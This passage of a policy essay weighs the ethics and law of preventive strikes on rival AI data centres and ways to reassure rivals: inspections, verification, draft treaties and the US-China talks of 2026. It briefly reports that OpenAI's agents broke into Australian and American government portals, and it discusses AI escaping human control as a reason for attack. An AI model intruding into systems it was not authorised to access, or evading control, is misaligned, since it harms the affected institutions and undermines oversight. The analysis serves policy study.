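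By Walzer's standard, an AI campus is usually just a sign of growing strength. A government might reasonably believe that waiting would increase the risk, but construction doesn't show an intent to injure, and a general-purpose data centre is weak evidence of preparation for war. The case would be different if the builder had threatened its neighbour and was training a model to disable that neighbour's defences.

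In "Preventive War" (2004), Luban rejects Walzer's rights-based defence of the usual rule and asks which rule would have the best results if states followed it. He concludes that a general permission for preventive war would make wars too frequent. But he would make an exception for serious threats from rogue states, by which he means militaristic states with an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on it, and a growing capacity to do harm. Such a state may be so likely to attack that its victims need not wait until the attack is imminent.

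Luban's exception doesn't cover threats to a country's hopes of a higher standard of living, so it excludes much of what governments fear from a rival's AI, such as lost markets and slower growth. The rest of the exception would be hard to apply fairly to the United States and China, because each could describe the other as the rogue state and neither would accept a neutral judge.

Critics dispute Luban's position from both sides. Shue (2005) reads it as largely a defence of the Bush policy and asks whether that policy makes even the United States safer. Dipert uses game-theory simulations to argue that letting every nation follow a policy of preventive war would not cause more wars than forbidding it. That could be true where the threat of attack deters states from building weapons, but the threat would deter builders of profitable data centres less.

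Killing construction workers and engineers is a problem for any theory that permits an attack, because they have threatened nobody and their government may not have decided to threaten anyone either. A person may shoot an attacker in self-defence, but not a neighbour who has bought a gun and might turn violent in two years. Defenders of prevention can answer that conspirators do wrong before they carry out their plan. That reply applies to a state that is planning aggression, but not to one whose leaders don't yet know what their model will be able to do. The objection is weaker against sabotage that kills nobody and is unlikely to start a war.

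Prediction errors make this worse. Forecasts from visible computing power can be wrong by a factor of five, so an attacker that relied on them might often kill people to stop a danger that would never have arisen. Any rule that let the United States bomb a data center in Horinger would also let China bomb one in Abilene. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this symmetry, but Luban thought a permission that every rival could use would make wars routine.

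### If the danger is loss of control

A government might attack because it fears that the rival's AI will escape human control and endanger everyone, including the people who built it. This danger hardly depends on the builder's intentions. Walzer's standard doesn't fit, because nobody intends to injure anyone. Luban also excludes threats whose gravity doesn't come from the target's deliberate acts, though one could reply that the builder is deliberately taking the risk.

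A closer comparison is a neighbour who keeps unstable explosives in a cellar. Most people would think it right to break in and remove them if the neighbour refused to listen and an explosion was imminent. International lawyers have a similar idea, the plea of necessity. Green notes that the UN's International Law Commission classed the Caroline raid under necessity rather than self-defence. In 1997 the International Court of Justice, ruling on a dispute over dams on the Danube, accepted that a danger far in the future can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable.

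Nobody can show that a particular AI project is certain to escape control. A plea of necessity also can't excuse breaking a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states can't set it aside, and Gill says the ban on force is widely accepted as one. At most, the plea might excuse sabotage that falls short of force.

The moral case for an attack rests on the scale of the possible harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people, and that bombing it has a 10% chance of starting a war that kills 500 million. On average, the project would kill 80 million people and the attack 50 million, which favors attacking. But if other developers carried on and the attack removed only a quarter of the danger, it would prevent 20 million deaths on average, fewer than it would cause. If future generations also count, the same reasoning favors attacking at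 a far lower probability of catastrophe, and could justify bombing on almost any suspicion.

A danger to everyone would also give every government a reason to act. If ten governments each had a 5% chance of wrongly judging a harmless project to be deadly, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one such mistake would be about 40%. A government that bombed its rival's project while continuing its own would also have to explain why its own was safe.

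### Enforcing a treaty by force

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tried to avoid that double standard. In a March 2023 article for TIME, he called for a worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He argued that states that agreed to the ban should be willing to use an airstrike to destroy a data centre that broke it, even in a country that had not signed. He thought they should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent such runs.

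A later draft treaty puts this into legal language. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. Under Article XII, a member may act when it has "credible evidence" that anyone, member or not, is doing or about to do forbidden work towards superintelligence. The member may use cyber sabotage, seize chips or bomb hardware. Except in emergencies, it must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publicly explain its aim and the conditions under which it will stop, and other members may not retaliate. The treaty's executive council reviews each action and can find that it was unnecessary or disproportionate.

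Consent makes an attack on a member a good deal easier to justify. International law permits force that the affected state has agreed to, although lawyers dispute whether a government that agreed in advance can still object. The moral objection is also weaker, because a member that violates the ban breaks a promise after fair warning, and the same rule binds its rivals. An attacker would also need evidence that forbidden work was happening, rather than a forecast of what the finished model could do. Inspectors could count chips much more reliably than anyone can predict capability, though the draft also covers work that a state only intends to begin.

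None of this applies to a state that never signed. The draft invokes Article 51, but its members can't turn another country's research into an armed attack by agreeing to call it one. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, Charter obligations also override those in any other treaty. If a strike were unlawful and serious enough, the target could use force in self-defence, and its allies could help. The Security Council could authorise a strike on a non-signatory if all five permanent members allowed it, which would give the strike a much stronger legal basis. The draft requires no such vote. Each member acts on its own judgement and is reviewed only afterwards, so the danger remains that one government out of many will make a mistake.

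### How certain an attacker would have to be

None of these standards gives a probability. They differ in what the attacker has to know and in how sure it has to be.

| Standard | What the attacker must show | Certainty required |
|---|---|---|
| Charter, read literally | An armed attack has begun | Practically complete |
| Caroline | An attack is about to begin and nothing else will stop it | Very high |
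| Last window | The enemy is committed and able to attack, and waiting would be too late | "Almost certainly" coming, though perhaps not soon |
| 2002 US strategy | A grave threat from a hostile state or group | No fixed level, and lower for greater threats |
| Walzer | Intent, active preparation and much greater risk in waiting | High for intent and preparation, lower for the attack itself |
| Luban | A serious threat from a rogue state | An attack is highly likely, at an unknown date |
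| Draft treaty | Forbidden work is under way or about to start | Credible evidence of the work, with no forecast of harm |

A government thinking only of its own interests might attack on much weaker evidence than the law and most moral theories require. If it expected the shift in power to last, a 20% chance that the rival's project would succeed might be enough. Yet even success would only make the rival stronger, and wouldn't show that it would attack. Self-interest therefore conflicts most with the law and most moral theories when a government's leaders believe that whoever wins the AI race will stay ahead for good.

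## Reassuring rivals about projects in progress

A state building AI can't count on the law to restrain a frightened rival, but it can try to make an attack look less attractive. Karl Mueller, in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, sorts the options into three approaches. The builder can protect its project so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to punish an attacker, or reassure the rival so that leaving the project alone looks better than attacking it.

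Protection doesn't depend on anyone's word, because the defences are in place before the rival decides. However, the builder has to pay for them in advance. Threats cost less at first, but the rival has to believe them, and if the red line is precise, the rival knows how far it can safely go.

Reassurance could include technology exchanges between American and Chinese firms, rules that make projects visible to outsiders, or data centres that the builder deliberately leaves open to attack. Mueller suggests that an AI project shared among American allies but excluding China might still calm Beijing a little, if Beijing expected the allies to restrain Washington. He warns that reputations change slowly and that rivals believe actions over words. Rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves.

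A builder can't fully pursue all three approaches. Burying a data centre protects it but removes the vulnerability that might have reassured a rival. Sharing technology reduces suspicion but also gives the rival better tools for an attack. Forces built to retaliate look much like forces built to strike first. Mueller finds some measures with few such side effects, including spare capacity and better ways to trace cyberattacks. He also advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military power, though he concedes that companies seeking investment are heard more on this subject than the government is.

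### Promises about a power that nobody has yet

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI made that easy. They divide this severe form of the commitment problem into two parts. The power shift problem is that penalties that matter to the United States today might seem trivial once it had overwhelming power. The type shift problem is that its intentions can change, because new leaders take office or the same leaders become more ambitious once dominance is within reach.

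A state can try to show good intentions by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of costly signal.

| Signal | When the state pays | Can restraint avoid or recover the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | A public promise that voters and allies would punish a leader for breaking |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Mobilising troops in a crisis |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | The upkeep of a foreign military base |
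| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, at least partly | Assets that a third party returns if the state keeps its word |

Their model shows why most of these signals fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one, and that a preventive war would leave either government 30 worse off. If the reputational damage from breaking a promise is 40, the aggressive government still gains 60 by breaking it. The damage would have to reach 100 to deter it.

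Sunk costs are worse at reassuring a rival. A restrained government would pay up to 30 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would pay up to 130, because avoiding the war also lets it win the prize. The rival therefore learns nothing about which kind of government it faces from seeing the money spent. Instalment costs have the same flaw.

Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising because a state could make them very large. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. But a loss that would be serious today might matter little after AGI has transformed the economy, and a government strong enough to overpower its rivals might also be able to take the chips back by force.

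A foreclosure guarantee would go further and make the feared act impossible. The United States might build only AI systems that could not design decisive weapons, or that refused to design them no matter who asked. Developers don't yet know how to make a model refuse reliably. A rival would also need proof that the known systems had these limits and that no secret system existed. Even a research model that looked harmless might produce science that others could turn into a weapon, or help build a successor without the limits.

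Patell and Guest also consider automatic punishments, such as a device that cuts power to important military data centres if the United States strikes first. They cite the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a diplomatic precedent, because United Nations sanctions would return under the deal unless the Security Council voted to prevent it. The sanctions did return in 2025, and Iran responded by declaring its new inspection agreement void, which shows that even a credible automatic penalty can end the cooperation it was meant to protect.

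Nearer-term measures are weaker. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could demand more say over the use of force, but the wording would need care. One 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI-run first strike might meet neither condition. New rules for secret weapons programmes might reassure a rival, or they might lead it to expect AI-designed weapons.

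Reassurance may still be worth trying because a rival may be unsure whether decisive dominance is possible, whether the United States will achieve it, and whether the United States would use it against the rival. If China thought each had a 60% chance of being true, the chance of all three would be about 22%. Signals that halved China's estimate of the third would reduce the combined chance to about 11%, which might be enough to prevent an attack even if China still distrusted the United States.

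But a promise not to threaten a country's survival doesn't cover the other losses a declining state fears, such as markets or territory. It also doesn't cover the danger that the builder will lose control of its AI.

### Relying on resilience

Michael Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, called Resilient Equilibrium, relies mainly on resilience but includes a formal commitment by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress. The two countries would also cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign projects, keep investing so as not to fall decisively behind, and prepare its infrastructure and population for AI-related harm. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work.

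Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It aims to avoid disaster however the AGI race turns out and to leave decision-makers as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it.

Resilience has a major advantage over promises because it doesn't require the rival to trust anybody. In the earlier two-period example, a raid with an even chance of stopping a project that would otherwise succeed was worth 0.25 to the attacker. If spare data centres cut that chance to one in ten, the raid would be worth 0.05, and even modest retaliation would outweigh it. The rival would still fear the shift in power and would have a reason to look for a better form of attack.

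Mazarr's plan also has conflicting aims. Under it, the United States would learn as much as possible about Chinese projects while hiding and dispersing its own. If China did the same, each side's projects would be harder to attack and harder to understand. Spare capacity at sites that everyone can see would avoid this problem, since a rival could count the sites but not destroy them all.

### Why inspections can make things worse

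A state could reassure a suspicious rival by letting it inspect the project, but states seldom agree to this. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). An arms agreement needs enough inspection to catch cheating, but the same inspection may reveal a state's weaknesses to its rival. A deal is possible only if some level of access is enough to catch cheating without exposing too much. Often no such level exists, and the states keep arming even though both would be better off with a deal.

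After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for forbidden weapons, and American intelligence used their operation to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. In December 1998, American and British aircraft bombed sites belonging to those services. Saddam had plenty to hide, but his complaint that inspections helped his enemies plan attacks had some basis.

An AI developer that admits inspectors risks having its project copied as well as bombed. Inspectors who walked through a campus could learn which transformer or cooling plant would be hardest to replace. If they examined the training code, they might learn how to build the model themselves. A government that is behind in AI gains more from such a visit than one that is ahead, so the two sides would also disagree about how much access was fair.

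Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear work takes place at a small number of separate sites, so inspectors can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft. AI is used throughout the civilian economy and the armed forces, and civilian and military systems can be almost identical. Proving that a model has no military use could therefore expose many other secrets. They conclude that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would not work for large general-purpose models.

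They propose that the leading states and companies form a cartel that keeps military AI distinguishable, for instance by running it on separate hardware or giving it marks that inspectors can detect. They cite long-range rockets as a precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles were in underground silos while space rockets stood above ground, so outsiders could tell them apart, although neither government made the change for that reason. A similar separation could help a rival recognise an AI-guided weapon, but it would help much less with a general model still in training, because nobody has yet chosen its military uses.

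Sarah Kreps considers secrecy the greater danger. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the superpowers contributed to repeated crises. She thinks it would be enough for governments and competing companies to see test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, without open code or intrusive inspection. She recognises that a country might lose by opening up while its rival stays secretive, and suggests small steps that each side can check.

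Openness reassures a rival only if the rival learns something reassuring, as in Bas and Coe's model of nuclear inspections. METR's November report on Anthropic's faster progress increased transparency, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls it the most influential new evidence behind a wave of alarm. Those alarmed were mostly safety researchers, who can't launch a military strike. A government that received similar news about a rival might react more dangerously.

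### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In the summer of 1983, American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. Under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the superpowers could build new early-warning radars only on the edge of their territory, facing outwards. This one was hundreds of miles inland and faced north-east across Siberia. Officials in Washington feared it would help guide a nationwide missile defence, which might have weakened the American nuclear deterrent.

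The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space. The Reagan administration publicly accused it of breaking the treaty, and the Soviets complained in turn about American radars in Greenland and Britain. In September 1987 they let a group of American congressmen and experts walk around the unfinished site. They suspended construction the next month.

The United States then said it would conclude no new treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood. In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions, and a month later he admitted to the Soviet parliament that it had violated the ABM Treaty.

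Several things made this outcome possible. The treaty gave both sides a clear rule, and satellites could detect the breach, because a radar's position and direction indicate much about its purpose. The unfinished radar was not an immediate danger, so Washington could wait. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted better relations and had more to gain from an arms treaty than from one radar.

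An AI campus offers few of these advantages. No treaty limits its size, and observers can't tell from its shape whether it will serve customers or train a dangerous model. The bargaining over Krasnoyarsk took six years, several times as long as it takes to build a large campus. An agreed limit on something visible would still be useful, however. If Washington and Beijing limited the size of a single AI site, either could use photographs to prove that the other was exceeding the limit and protest while the site was still being built.

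### What outsiders could verify now

Baker, Kulp and colleagues set out six ways to check compliance with an international agreement in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). One uses security features built into AI chips, and two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips. The remaining three depend on people, such as protected whistleblowers. Ideally, a device could confirm that a data centre had followed the rules without revealing the model or its data. Much of this technology doesn't exist yet or has not faced serious attempts to defeat it. Patell and Guest report an estimate that one family of chip-based safeguards may need several years of development.

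Employees of the leading laboratories are no more optimistic. In July 2026, 1,224 of them signed a letter saying that the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the whole frontier and asking the American government to support an international effort to develop them. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints in full. The same month, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a plan for a joint American and Chinese pause of a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* calls some of the plan's methods for preventing cheating "pretty far-out".

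Human inspectors are the most practical tool at present. METR needed four researchers and 11 weeks at Anthropic to reach its estimate, and the company has said it will give six METR staff access much like an employee's. But Mother Jones notes that such access depends on company policy. METR is a friendly American nonprofit and still had to leave its best evidence unpublished, so a Chinese inspector is unlikely to see it. A team that both governments trusted might report only its conclusion, but Beijing would then have to rely on the team's judgement.

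For now, two governments could probably verify the number and rough size of each other's large, known data centres, and could interview some of the staff. They could not confidently verify what the chips were computing, or that no other training run existed. A builder that badly wanted to prove it had paused could switch off a whole campus, and its rival could detect that the heat had disappeared. But the builder would lose the income from those chips, and the rival would still wonder about the other campuses.

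### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Dario Amodei said the reasons were security and alignment (making AI behave as people intend), and that no particular incident had prompted the decision. According to WPXI, he called six weeks substantial and said the delay would be longer if the safety work was not ready by January.

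A foreign government could check very little of this, because it can't see the company's schedule or its safety work. The best evidence that Anthropic moved a date is in the prospectus for its stock market listing. As Tech Trenches points out, the company had already told investors there on 26 October that it was delaying a new base model by more than a month, and a false statement would carry legal risk. That risk makes an outright lie unlikely, but it doesn't help an outsider judge how much the delay will slow the company.

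The effect is probably small. The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, perhaps partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. Three days is less than 2% of a six-month lead over China, so an official in Beijing worried about American progress would have no reason to worry less.

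Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and the company decides which projects count, so outsiders would again have to trust it.

Anthropic was not trying to reassure China when it delayed its model. Amodei wants responsible practices to spread between companies, but Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Anthropic also pushes its competitors to race towards superintelligence. One purpose of the delay was to make the model harder to steal, which is sensible but less reassuring to any rival that had planned to catch up by theft. In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei also warned about authoritarian states, which is unlikely to have reassured Beijing. He called for licensed outside testers and for evaluators inside AI companies. If Congress required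 them, a later delay could come with some independent evidence.

### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, their officials agreed in September on a formal dialogue and an "incident line" for AI emergencies. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted the two sides to agree on the main dangers, and named uncontrollable AI agents and non-state hackers. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

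An incident line could prevent one kind of mistaken attack. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, OpenAI's agents had broken into an Australian government portal and American government websites that year. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for sabotage. A quick, honest call could prevent retaliation if the Americans had noticed the accident and the Chinese believed them. Officials had still not settled the details of the line on the day the leaders met in Shenzhen in November.

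According to Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed at that meeting, on 19 November, that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported a vaguer appeal by Xi to keep AI under human control. Neither side has said how the other could verify its compliance, and software that requires human approval today can later be updated to act without it.

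The leaders were further apart on building AI. Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" AI regulation. Days earlier, his government had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology, and China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures. The meeting produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

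None of the publicly reported agreements covers a project under construction. The two governments have not made the promise Mazarr proposes, to leave each other's data centres alone, or agreed to tell each other about large training runs. In Patell and Guest's terms, almost everything so far is cheap talk, meaning statements a government can make without giving anything up. Patell and Guest still see some value in it, because regular meetings let each side check whether the other's aims have changed, and because stronger commitments need a starting point.

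The talks also depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump has about two years left in office, and the first important model trained at a data centre begun now may come under his successor.
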